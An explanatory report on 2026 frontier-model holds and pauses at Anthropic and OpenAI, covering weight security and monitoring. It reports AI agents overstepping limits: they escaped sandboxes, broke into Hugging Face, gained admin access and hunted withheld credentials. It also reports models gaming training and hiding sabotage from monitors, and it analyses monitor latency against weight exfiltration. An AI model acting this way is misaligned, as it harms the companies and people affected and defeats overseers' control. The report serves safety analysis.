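Six weeks after Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, it still withheld a model from the public. On 7 April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model it had trained. It had no plan to make the model generally available, largely because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. About 50 organisations could use it for cyber defence under a programme called Project Glasswing. Nine weeks later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a related model with more safeguards, to the public.

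### A model that finds and exploits software flaws

Mythos Preview can find zero-days, which are flaws that a program's makers don't know about, and write code that exploits them. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes thousands of serious flaws that the model had found, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tools had run five million times without detecting the flaw.

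Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical document published with the model, describes more controlled tests. In one, the company gave its models 50 types of crash from an old version of Firefox, with some of the browser's other defences removed, and asked them to turn one into a working attack. The previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, had exploited these flaws twice in several hundred earlier attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded very reliably, although almost every success used the same two bugs.

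An outside tester found that the model could also break into a simulated company network, a job that would take an expert more than ten hours, though nobody was defending the network. The model failed on a simulation of industrial equipment, and it found no new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox. The results suggest a serious danger to poorly defended organisations, but the danger to well-defended ones is less clear.

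The first count of flaws came from Anthropic itself. By May, outside security firms had checked most of a sample of 1,752 flaws in open-source software that the model had rated high or critical, and Anthropic had checked the rest. About 91% were real and 62% were as serious as the model had estimated. Anthropic published these figures in an update also called *Project Glasswing* (2026).

### Who got access, and on what terms

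Project Glasswing began with 11 partners besides Anthropic, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered them a total of up to $100 million of free use, after which they would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Some partners had already been using the model for several weeks when Anthropic announced it.

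The terms allowed only defensive security work. Anthropic used software to monitor for signs of misuse, from writing computer worms to ordinary searches for flaws, but did not block suspicious requests, because that would also have stopped defenders from doing their jobs. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on choosing trustworthy customers. It kept the filters that block help with biological weapons.

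Access widened in stages.

| Date in 2026 | Who could use the model or its successors | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic's staff and internal systems | A 24-hour review beforehand, then monitoring |
| 7 April | About 50 organisations | Defensive security work only |
| 2 June | About 150 more organisations, in more than 15 countries | Each must first meet Anthropic's security requirements |
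| 9 June | The public (Fable 5); existing Mythos Preview users (Mythos 5) | Fable 5 blocks dangerous requests; Mythos 5 has some safeguards lifted |
| 6 October | Security professionals who qualify | Three levels of access; Glasswing members move to one of them |

The June release came sooner than Anthropic's statements had suggested. On 2 June, Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built safeguards strong enough for a general release. A week later it released Fable 5. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) describes safeguards that stop ordinary users from hacking infrastructure or asking about sensitive biology. Anthropic's public statements don't make clear whether the safeguards were nearly finished on 2 June or whether it accepted weaker ones than it had wanted. The US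 government later issued an export control directive to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but by late November Anthropic had released updates to both lines, as Scripps News reported.

The hold gave defenders a head start, but they could use only part of it. By 22 May, the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their software. Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws in open-source projects, and the volunteers and small teams who maintain those projects had fixed 75. A fix took two weeks on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Software makers usually get 90 days to fix a flaw before its finder publishes it. Even for a flaw reported on the day of the announcement, that period would have run until 6 July, almost four weeks after Fable 5's public release.

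Limited release also excludes most potential users. Anthropic expected that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would need the strongest tools, but Project Glasswing had reached only about 200 organisations by June. Simon Willison, an independent software developer without access, still thought the risks were credible and that giving trusted teams extra time was "a reasonable trade-off".

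### Misuse was the reason for the hold, not theft

In its announcements, Anthropic said it held the model back because customers could misuse it, and it did not give theft of the weights as a reason. In the May update, the company wrote that it had not released models of this class because nobody had safeguards strong enough to prevent severe harm.

Anthropic's policy did not require it to withhold the model, as the company pointed out in a footnote to the system card. The four dangers it had assessed under the policy did not include cyberattacks by customers. Anthropic thought the risk from new chemical and biological weapons would have stayed low even after a general release. It could therefore have reversed its decision without breaking the policy.

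Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published the same day, gives the main public account of how the company protected the weights. It lists ten controls, the same number as the August report. Several deal with stolen passwords. The systems that hold the weights accept logins only from devices that Anthropic manages and has approved, and they reject requests from outside approved network locations even if the credentials are valid. Other rules stop anyone from writing the weights to cloud storage outside the company's protected area. To protect its intellectual property, Anthropic removed some of the text about its two-person approvals.

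These controls were part of the ASL-3 standard, which still did not aim to stop sophisticated insiders or states using chains of zero-days. Anthropic wrote that stopping them would need investments "beyond what we've currently achieved".

Anthropic's policy did not call for stronger security. It recommends security at about RAND's SL4 for models that could help create new biological weapons or automate AI research, and Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview could do neither. But a model that finds zero-days in every major operating system is clearly useful to spy agencies even if it can do neither. By announcing this ability, Anthropic also told those agencies what they could gain by stealing the model.

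The model may have made the ASL-3 standard less adequate, because the standard is based on the assumption that criminals are much less able than states to find and combine unknown flaws. A criminal group with access to a model like Mythos Preview could mount attacks that previously needed a state's experts. Anthropic could also use this ability for defence, and it was increasingly using the model to look for weaknesses in its own sandboxes.

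Withholding a model from release does not protect weights that already exist, and Anthropic's list of controls included nothing specific to Mythos Preview. The company could not cut the model off from outside networks while partners were using it. Partners could reach it through Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as Anthropic, so copies of the weights were probably in several companies' data centres. Serving fewer customers may have required fewer machines, but Anthropic published no figures showing how much this reduced the weights' exposure.

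### Internal use during the hold

Anthropic's staff used the model heavily throughout the hold for research, coding, data generation, model training and security work, sometimes with little human supervision. Mythos Preview often ran as an agent with access to computing resources. It couldn't change access permissions, but Anthropic occasionally gave it relatively sensitive access and acknowledged that this increased the risk of exposing data.

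Before widening internal access to the model on 24 February, the company carried out a 24-hour review, the first time it had done so. It limited access to a small testing group and kept the model out of tools that would let it act by itself. Staff from the alignment, interpretability and security teams then ran about a dozen assessments. They replayed a week of real coding requests, checked whether the model was hiding dangerous abilities, and tried to get it to steal its own weights or the company's most important cryptographic keys. The model refused to help with either kind of theft, even under pressure. Research leaders reviewed the results before letting the rest of the company use the model.

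The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* calls this review an important detail that others overlooked. But the review missed the behaviour that later worried Anthropic most. Testers found it hard to imitate long sessions of independent work, and the 24-hour limit encouraged them to focus on obvious failures.

Anthropic later recorded a few dozen significant incidents in internal use, nearly all involving early versions of the model. Some of these versions searched computer memory for passwords and other credentials that staff had deliberately withheld. One published internal code on a public website against the user's wishes. In a test, a simulated user asked an early version to escape from a sandbox and send a message to the researcher in charge. It did both, then posted details of its method on several obscure public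 websites without being asked. The sandbox was separate from the system that held the weights, and the model showed no ability to reach them.

Anthropic adjusted the training in response and considered the final version much improved. It announced the model six weeks after the first internal release. Its February Risk Report had discussed no model more capable than Opus 4.6.

### The reported access on launch day

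Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (21 April 2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the model since the day Anthropic announced it. Bloomberg cited one unnamed person and documents its reporters had seen.

Other outlets added details but mostly relied on Bloomberg. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* reports that the group used the credentials of a member who worked as a contractor for Anthropic, and public information from a data leak at Mercor, an AI start-up. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* reports that the group guessed the model's web address. Both accounts can be true, since the leaked information might have made the address easier to guess. The group reportedly used the model for harmless tasks,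 not cyberattacks.

Anthropic confirmed less than Bloomberg reported. Arab News' *Anthropic’s mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) quotes a spokesperson who said the company was investigating "a report claiming unauthorized access" through a supplier's systems. The Next Web reports that Anthropic had found no evidence of any effect on its core systems. Anthropic does not appear to have published the outcome of its investigation. The access itself is fairly well supported, but the launch-day timing depends on Bloomberg's source and documents.

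If the report is right, the group used the model for two weeks before the story came out. Anthropic's monitoring may not have helped much, because it looked for signs of cyber misuse and harmless requests would not have triggered it. Restricting who may use a model requires checking users' identities as well as what they ask.

The group could send requests to the model and read its answers, but there is no sign that it obtained the weights. Anthropic could cut off access and could in principle see what the group had asked. The controls Anthropic described for the weights should also have stopped this method, because a contractor's password would not have been enough without an approved device, an approved network location and a second employee's consent. The incident did not test those controls, so it does not show that they failed.

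The apparent unauthorized access counts modestly against Anthropic's general security. The company had chosen its partners carefully, but people apparently got in through a contractor on the first day. Shortly before the launch, it had also leaked a draft announcement of the model through human error and a misconfigured publishing system, as Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* describes. Neither lapse required a skilled attacker. Weight security depends partly on the same contractors, suppliers and everyday settings, so two lapses within weeks give outsiders some reason to expect others.

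### What the hold cost Anthropic

In October, while defending Anthropic's record, Amodei claimed that the company had held Mythos back for four months, according to Constantin's *I take responsibility* (2026). *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical Tech Trenches article about Anthropic, quotes him as writing that this probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

Outsiders can check that three and a half months passed between the first internal release on 24 February and the general release of Fable 5 on 9 June. The hold was shorter than that, because the February model was an early version that still behaved badly in ways Anthropic later corrected, and a developer always needs some time between a first internal version and a public release. Counting from the April announcement, the hold lasted nine weeks.

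On 2 June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within six to 12 months, which allows a rough estimate of how much of its lead it lost. If the forecast is right, those companies would catch up about eight to 14 months after the April announcement, and a nine-week hold used up 15% to 27% of that time. If both the hold and the lead are counted from February, the share is 23% to 38%. Either could be called a significant chunk of the lead. The closest rival might have caught up sooner than the rest, which would make the share larger.

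Anthropic mainly gave up time on the market. The release delay didn't stop research, because its researchers had the model throughout, unlike in the training delay Anthropic announced in November. Withholding the model also made it harder for rivals to distill, which would have protected some of Anthropic's lead. The company gave away up to $100 million of use but gained close working relationships with some of the world's largest technology companies.

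Tech Trenches doubts Anthropic's accounts of its own restraint more generally, because the company supplies the evidence and decides when it has done enough. The article mainly criticizes the November delay, whose original start date nobody outside the company had seen. The Mythos hold is easier to verify, since Anthropic published the February date in April, long before Amodei cited the cost. It is harder to check what Anthropic would otherwise have done, because it has not published a planned release date for Mythos Preview or an estimate of the sales it lost.

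## OpenAI's Astra, August and September 2026: pausing work that did not meet new security rules

Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public in April 2026 but kept using it for its own research. In August, OpenAI paused some of its work on Astra, a model it had not yet released, because it could no longer rule out that Astra had reached the highest danger level in its policy. The pause covered work that did not meet a new set of security rules. The rest continued, and on 3 September OpenAI began to release the model as GPT-6 Astra.

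### What the policy requires at High and at Critical

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of ability: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. A model reaches the High level when it makes a known route to severe harm significantly easier, and the Critical level when it could open a route with no ready precedent. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The table gives the rules for cyberattacks.

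| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| What the model can do | Automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate the discovery and use of software flaws that matter in practice | Find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and write working attacks without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
| Before release | Safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk | The same |
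| During development | Security controls that meet the High standard; safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use | Safeguards and security controls that sufficiently minimise the risk, even if OpenAI never plans to release the model |
| If the protections aren't ready | No release | "Halt further development" until OpenAI has specified what would meet a Critical standard |

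The Critical threshold therefore does require OpenAI to halt development, but only until it has specified the standard, which could be long before it has built the protections. A separate rule requires safeguards to sufficiently minimise the risk during development. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* mentions this second rule in its short account of the two thresholds but leaves out the halt.

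OpenAI did not define "further development". The phrase could mean work on only the model that crossed the threshold or on every model at least as capable, as in Anthropic's 2024 pause rule. The framework has no deletion clause like the one in Anthropic's earlier policy.

In April 2025, OpenAI had not yet written the Critical standard. An appendix to its framework lists security controls for High models, including encryption, separated networks, strong logins and access limits. The appendix mentions "external and internal adversaries" but doesn't specify how capable they might be, whereas Anthropic's ASL-3 standard named the groups its security controls should stop. OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical.

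OpenAI makes these decisions internally. A Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI leaders reviews the evidence and makes recommendations. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive chooses, then decides, and may accept the remaining risk or act without the group. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

Under its 2024 policy, Anthropic treated a model as dangerous if it could not show that the model was below a threshold. OpenAI has no such rule for doubtful cases. It requires extra safeguards for models that it forecasts will reach Critical, so a model that might be Critical clearly needs them. It is debatable whether such a model also triggers the halt.

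### From the Hugging Face break-in to the release of Astra

In July 2026, during a test of cyber abilities, agents running on two OpenAI models got out of the company's closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI linked the break-in to its own models on 20 July and disclosed it the next day. An unreleased research model was responsible for most of the break-in, and Astra was not involved.

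On 19 July, agents from another unreleased model gained administrator control over part of OpenAI's own research systems, according to the company's technical report on the incident. That model belonged to the same family as Astra but had different later training.

OpenAI first paused work immediately after the break-in. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the company stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. OpenAI soon restored limited code execution, then checked each job before letting it resume.

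On the evening of 6 August, after several days of tests, OpenAI concluded that it "cannot rule out" Critical cyber abilities in Astra. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), along with stricter controls and a pause on any internal Astra work that did not yet meet them. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) describes the slowdown as required by the framework.

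| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 20–21 July | Linked the Hugging Face break-in to its models and disclosed it |
| After the break-in (exact dates unclear) | Paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release |
| 7 August | Announced that Astra might be Critical; paused Astra work that fell short of the new controls |
| 18 August | Reported the two-week pause; its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold |
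| 26 August | Published its report on the break-in; the large run was still on hold |
| 28 August | Restarted the large run |
| 1 September | Designated Astra as Critical, the first of its models at that level |
| 3 September | Began releasing Astra |

The two-week pause seems to have been a response to the Hugging Face incident rather than to Astra's test results. If it was over by 18 August, as OpenAI's announcement implies, it had begun by 4 August, before the company reached its conclusion about Astra. OpenAI wrote in September that the pause came after the incident, and *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists the delay to its training runs among the company's responses to the break-in. The framework's rule for Critical models therefore can't explain why the pause began, though it may explain why the largest run stayed on hold afterwards.

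The break-in also explains why OpenAI paused reinforcement learning in particular. The company found that during this training, the model behind most of the attack had increasingly learned to cheat on tasks and probe the systems around it. Sometimes the training had rewarded it for doing so. Training stronger models the same way might have produced more of this behaviour.

The case for calling Astra Critical rests mainly on OpenAI's own tests. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes experiments in which staff gave the model a goal and then only supervised it for safety. Astra took 29 hours to break through the defences of a copy of a web browser that lacked some of the usual protections, and another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official version. It also took full control of a well-protected operating system within 12 hours, starting from an ordinary user's account.

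The results from Irregular, an outside security firm, were less clear. Astra solved 86 of its 226 hardest-style challenges, against 34 for OpenAI's previous leading model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but did not successfully attack a fully hardened target. OpenAI could have cited that failure to keep Astra at High. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online commentary on the 2025 text, called the Critical cyber threshold "extremely high", so the Critical designation was a stricter judgement than might have been expected.

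OpenAI restarted the large run four days before the designation. The run was for future versions of Astra, which the company presumably expected to be at least as capable. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had resumed the run only once new safety and security requirements were in place. It was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

OpenAI released Astra with restrictions similar to those on Mythos. The version for ordinary users refused 91.5% of a set of adversarial cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Only a small group of testers could use Astra for the most advanced security work, though OpenAI planned to give more defenders this access. Later in September, OpenAI shelved a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, for other reasons.

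### Which controls guard the weights and which contain the model

Encrypting checkpoints is the control that most directly protects the weights. A thief who copies an encrypted file needs the key to read it, so encryption protects against stolen disks and break-ins to storage. But chips need the decrypted weights to run the model, and a thief who controls a machine running it, or an employee who can get the key, may be able to get around the encryption. OpenAI combined encryption with tighter control over access to the files. Its August announcements did not mention protecting the weights while chips are using them, which RAND's SL4 requires.

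Workload isolation means that any code a model writes runs inside a sandbox. For the riskiest work, OpenAI required a virtual machine, a simulated computer with no direct access to the real one underneath. This isolation mainly protects against the model itself. OpenAI had good reason to want more than one layer of protection, because Astra broke 10 of 22 components in a test inspired by the company's internal systems, while GPT-5.6 Sol broke one. The company stressed that its security does not depend on those components alone.

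Network isolation limits where a program can send and receive data. OpenAI designed its new controls so that a single compromised job would not give an attacker a path to the internet or to the company's other networks. It put one set of limits around each sandbox and another around the whole cluster. These limits help against a thief as well as a runaway model. OpenAI also monitors approved connections for unusually large transfers, which should help it detect theft of model weights because they are very large files.

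Standing privileges are access rights that an account keeps even when no one needs them. An attacker who takes over an account gets them too, so reducing them makes each account less valuable to steal. In July, the agents that took control of OpenAI's research systems also got login tokens for the service where the company stores its secrets. If the keys for encrypted checkpoints are in a service like that, an attacker with enough privileges can decrypt the weights.

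OpenAI's monitoring starts with small detectors that check the model's internal activity at every token, or word fragment, it produces. They pass anything suspicious to automated systems that use more computing power and examine the model's reasoning and use of tools for signs of data theft, destructive behaviour or attempts to get around safeguards. Before the break-in, OpenAI monitored only the work it considered riskiest. It now requires monitoring of all reinforcement learning and tests that involve tools for any model as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Since 7 August it has also monitored every other use of Astra with tools.

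OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used to run the monitored models. A reinforcement learning run also uses computing power to update the weights, and monitoring adds nothing to that part. If running the model takes half of the computing in a run, monitoring adds about 10% to the total.

The weakness of this control is that it depends partly on what the model writes while it reasons. OpenAI reported that Astra is better than its predecessor at controlling this written reasoning and less likely to reveal wrongdoing in it. When testers told the model to avoid detection, it sometimes carried out sabotage that the monitors missed. The detectors that inspect internal activity may make up for some of this, but OpenAI still said it takes the trend seriously.

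OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of the monitors detecting something worrying. For the most serious alerts, staff then have another 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm, and if they can't, the company expects them to stop the activity. A dangerous job could therefore run for about an hour after the monitors first detect it.

An alert due within an hour may come too late to stop a model from copying its own weights. At one gigabit per second, about 450 gigabytes can leave in an hour, less than a quarter of a two-terabyte model. At ten gigabits per second, the whole model could leave in about 27 minutes, before the alert was due. The alert is therefore much more useful if something else limits how fast data can leave. OpenAI tested its new monitoring on records of the July incident and concluded that the monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before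 the agents entered Hugging Face's systems.

The table summarises what each control does about the two dangers. The entries are inferred from how the controls work, and OpenAI did not sort them this way.

| Control | Against a thief who wants the weights | Against a model that exceeds its limits |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint encryption and tighter access | Strong in storage, weaker while the model is running | Some help: the model can't read a copy without the key |
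| Workload isolation | Little, unless the thief attacks through the model's code | Strong |
| Network isolation | Helps if the thief works over the network | Strong |
| Fewer standing privileges | Reduces what a stolen account can reach | Reduces what a model can reach |
| Monitoring of models | None if the thief simply copies the file | Strong, unless the model hides what it is doing |
| 30-minute alert | The same as monitoring | Limits the damage but doesn't prevent it |

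Most of this effort went into containing the model. In its September post, OpenAI named two ways Astra could cause severe harm: malicious use and unauthorised actions by the model itself. It did not include theft, although its main protections against malicious users don't work on a stolen copy. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* described cyber misuse as a fairly small concern for models that customers reach through a company's service, because the company can withdraw a model that people are clearly misusing. That reasoning doesn't apply to theft, because the company can't withdraw a stolen copy.

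Astra, like Mythos Preview, is an obvious target for intelligence agencies, and the Financial Times report in December suggests that the August measures did not make OpenAI's weights safe from them.

### What continued during the pause

OpenAI's customers saw no interruption. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reported that work on customer products and other research continued, as did smaller-scale training and testing, while the largest run waited. Some Astra training and tests met the new rules and went ahead. On 18 August, a "significant number" of Astra jobs were still waiting for OpenAI to move them to more secure systems, starting with safety and alignment work.

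The two August announcements described pauses in reinforcement learning and in work that used tools. They did not mention a pause in pretraining, the stage that Anthropic would delay in November. Pausing reinforcement learning slows the development of stronger weights, but Astra's existing weights were still on OpenAI's computers, and staff whose work met the new rules could keep using them.

OpenAI wrote that the new requirements had added great cost and delays to its most advanced research, but it gave no figure. Experts told Fortune that the computing used to investigate the break-in probably cost $4 million to $15 million. That estimate doesn't include the pause, and the lost research time probably cost far more.

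Pausing only the work that doesn't meet the security rules has practical advantages over stopping everything. Each research team has a reason to meet the rules, because its work stays on hold until it does. This approach also weakens the argument that a company can't stop unless its competitors do, since the company gives up only the work it can't yet do safely. A company could keep such a rule in place for years, which would be much harder with a complete halt.

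The disadvantage is that outsiders can't tell how much work has stopped. OpenAI wrote the rules, decided which jobs met them and did not publish how many passed or failed. A company could announce such a pause while delaying very little. OpenAI's delay to its largest run is better evidence that the pause set back its work, although the company has not said when that run would otherwise have started.

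Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests that the pause may have been the first public example of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns. The earlier hold on Mythos Preview delayed the model's release but did not affect research. According to Forlini, OpenAI had never before paused any part of its development for safety reasons.

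### Whether OpenAI followed its framework

Forlini treats the Critical level as a commitment to pause development and reports that OpenAI had determined by 18 August that Astra had reached it. OpenAI's post that day was more cautious, describing preliminary evidence that Astra "may meet" the threshold. The difference matters because the framework's halt applies to models that have reached Critical.

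On a narrow reading, the halt could apply only from 1 September, when OpenAI made the designation. OpenAI had its new requirements by then, so it had nothing left to wait for. This reading follows the words of the framework but gives a company a reason to postpone the formal finding until its protections are ready. OpenAI tightened its controls within a day of its first doubts, so it did not use the delay to avoid acting. Under the framework, it should also begin work on safeguards before any formal finding.

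On a stricter reading of its rule, OpenAI should have stopped all development of Astra on 6 August, when it could no longer say that the model was below the threshold, and not resumed until it had specified a Critical standard. OpenAI could reply that it specified one the next day, when it listed isolated test environments, restricted networks, encryption and monitoring. But that list was general, and on 18 August the company said it had spent the weeks since the break-in defining stronger requirements and starting to put them in place. Some work on Astra continued in the meantime, so on this reading OpenAI probably fell short of its own rule.

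Without a definition of Critical protection, it is hard to choose between these readings. On 28 May, ten weeks before the Astra results, OpenAI (2026) still called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. It had said it expected, but did not promise, to update the text before a model reached Critical, and the update was supposed to define Critical protection before the definition was needed. OpenAI apparently didn't manage this. On 18 August it was still promising to "evolve" the framework, and in September it measured Astra against the same two cyber conditions as in the 2025 version.

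*Independent evaluation bodies must make the threshold determinations*, an online critique, similarly complains that OpenAI never defined which protections would meet the Critical standard. It also argues that outside bodies, not OpenAI, should decide when a model has crossed a threshold. It is more concerned about AI that improves itself, for which it found no outside testing, than about cyber abilities, for which it named three outside testers. Outside testing would not have settled the dispute about the halt, which depends on what OpenAI had promised to do about the results.

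The published security rules for High models are too general for an outsider to tell whether OpenAI was meeting them in July. OpenAI had treated models as High in cybersecurity since February, and its framework required encryption, isolated workloads and limited access for all of them. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the July break-in, was at that level. Afterwards, OpenAI reduced standing privileges and removed vulnerable services that its research jobs shared. Its systems may have met the High standard in July, in which case the standard was too weak, or they may have fallen short of it.

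OpenAI appears to have followed its procedure for the release. It compiled an internal report on Astra's safeguards, the Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership decided that the safeguards were sufficient for a public launch. The company published a summary and withheld details that might help attackers. It also met the general requirement for safeguards during development, at least by its own judgement. It remains unclear whether OpenAI met the requirement to halt development, which was the part of the policy most like a promise to pause. In its announcements, the company did not rely on the clause that lets it relax its safeguards when a rival has weaker ones.

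### The model that OpenAI deactivated

OpenAI has not publicly named the research model that carried out most of the Hugging Face break-in, but called it Internal Model 1 in its August account. The model was similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI had trained it to keep working at difficult tasks and to cooperate with other agents. Only a few staff used it, and OpenAI never intended to release it.

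In an update on 28 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that it had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" the model from research access. According to the technical report of 26 August, OpenAI kept the weights. It had moved the checkpoints to restricted storage and removed the available copies from the places where researchers had kept them. It had also begun rekeying the checkpoints, which normally means encrypting them again with new keys.

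OpenAI therefore withdrew the model from use and deleted only surplus copies. This is close to retiring a model while keeping the file, but it protects the file much better than retirement alone would. New keys are a sensible precaution after agents reached the company's store of secrets, because old keys cannot decrypt the newly encrypted files.

Deactivating the model took several days. By 23 July, OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work with this family of models and locked down their weights. Two days later, it stopped all training and use of the model and of others derived from it. On 29 July, it found another, little-used checkpoint from the same family and shut that down too. If OpenAI had ordered the deletion of every copy on 23 July, it would have missed at least this one. A developer that promises to delete a dangerous model needs a complete record of its checkpoints before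 it has to delete them.

OpenAI has not explained why it kept the weights. Investigators may have needed them, because the company was trying to find out how training had produced the behaviour, and METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, were doing their own review. But as long as the weights exist, someone could steal them, and the model has already shown that it can break into another company's systems. The report also sets conditions for bringing models back into use, including restricted environments, monitoring and review of each job, so OpenAI may use this one again.

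## Anthropic's six-week training delay, November 2026

On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic was moving the start of a model's pretraining from November to January 2027, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve the model's weight security and alignment. OpenAI's pauses in August had held up work on models that already existed, whereas Anthropic had not begun training this one. The delay is the clearest case of a developer putting off training partly to protect weights from theft.

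Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The delay's purpose was "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety," and Amodei said that no safety or security incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted it.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), the essay that announced the delay, Amodei still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because he thought that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the technology has great benefits, and that companies can build it safely. But he thought companies now had to slow down enough to do so, and he presented the delay as one of several voluntary steps. In February, Anthropic had withdrawn its general promise to pause, but the delay followed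 the order set by its 2023 policy, which required protection against theft before the company trained a dangerous model.

### Why Anthropic delayed before pretraining

Before pretraining begins, there is no new model to steal. Pretraining produces a base model, which is the starting point for later training. If the developer pauses that later training, as happened with Astra, the base model's weights remain on its computers.

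Delaying a training run before it starts is also cheaper than interrupting it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) notes that training a leading model can take weeks or months and cost many millions of dollars. A company that discovers a security problem halfway through must either interrupt the run or continue with weak protection. If it finds the problem before training starts, it can use the computers for something else.

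Anthropic could perhaps have started training in November and moved the run to more secure machines later. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the run lasts 90 days, uses computing power at a steady rate, and needs four times as much in total as the company's best existing model did. The new model would match the existing model's total after about 23 days. Until then, a thief would probably do better to steal the existing model, so the first three weeks of training would add little danger.

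Moving a run may leave copies of the checkpoints on the old machines, and an intruder there could learn the training methods before the move. Better methods could also make the new model overtake the old one sooner. Waiting avoids these problems, but on these numbers a delay of about three weeks could have given the company much of the security benefit.

The case for waiting is stronger for alignment. Anthropic is reviewing its pretraining data, and it can't easily remove the influence of bad data from a finished model without training it again. It is also assessing major new training methods for safety and ease of monitoring before it uses them.

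Anthropic's existing models, including the unreleased Model 2, benefit only if the new security measures cover them as well.

### How Anthropic is using the time

Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic has begun to require highly restricted computing clusters for training and running its most sensitive models. Of the company's measures, this one addresses theft most directly. The requirement matters because a secure cluster is much less useful if staff can keep another copy of the weights somewhere more convenient. Anthropic also plans to move more of its research into similar environments to protect its training methods.

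Anthropic has also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, Mathur reports. Amodei said this was typical of what AI tools for finding flaws were uncovering across the industry. The count is hard to interpret because most of the issues may have been minor, and one serious remaining flaw could matter more than thousands of fixed ones. It does show that Anthropic's systems had many unfixed problems while the company was already training and running models it considered too dangerous for general release.

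Anthropic is also replacing software from outside suppliers with its own, which it says it can write faster with Claude's help. An attacker who tampers with a widely used program can reach every company that installs it. A model attempted this kind of tampering in the UK AI Security Institute's July tests. Writing replacements removes some of these routes of attack, but the new code will also contain mistakes, and fewer outsiders will examine it. Shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell during trading that day as investors reacted to the plan, according to Mynavi News.

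Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mainly from its reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (running trained models) teams. It is now moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. These people know the systems that hold the weights, so they should be useful to the security team. The delay also makes it easier to spare the pretraining staff. Amodei's figures cover all four kinds of work together, so the number working to prevent theft of the weights could be much smaller.

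The next table sets out which of these measures benefit from a delay. The entries are inferred from how each measure works.

| Measure | Effect on theft | Does it help to delay training? |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted clusters | Fewer people and programs can reach the weights | Yes: a run that starts there leaves no copies elsewhere |
| Fixing internal flaws | Fewer ways into the network | Only a little: most fixes can continue during training |
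| Replacing outside software | Fewer suppliers for an attacker to exploit | Yes, for software used in training: changing it during a run could disrupt the run |
| Moving staff | More people available for security | Yes: pretraining staff have less to do |
| Reviewing data and training methods | None | Yes: later changes may mean training again |

Six weeks is not long enough to secure the weights against the most capable states, so the delay makes more sense as time to finish work already under way. Anthropic had disclosed by 26 October that it was postponing the run, so its security team had at least nine weeks' notice before any January start.

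### A 14-day wait and other restrictions

Anthropic announced other restrictions with the delay. Tech Trenches reports that it is holding back the general release of some newer models until it has better classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests. It also limited the internal use of one model. Only the limit on internal use could make the weights harder to steal.

The most unusual step is a trial 14-day waiting period after Anthropic finishes training a model that advances the frontier of AI capability. During this period, Anthropic will not use the model for research meant to make later models more capable, but its staff may use it for security, alignment and safety work once the company has cleared it for internal use.

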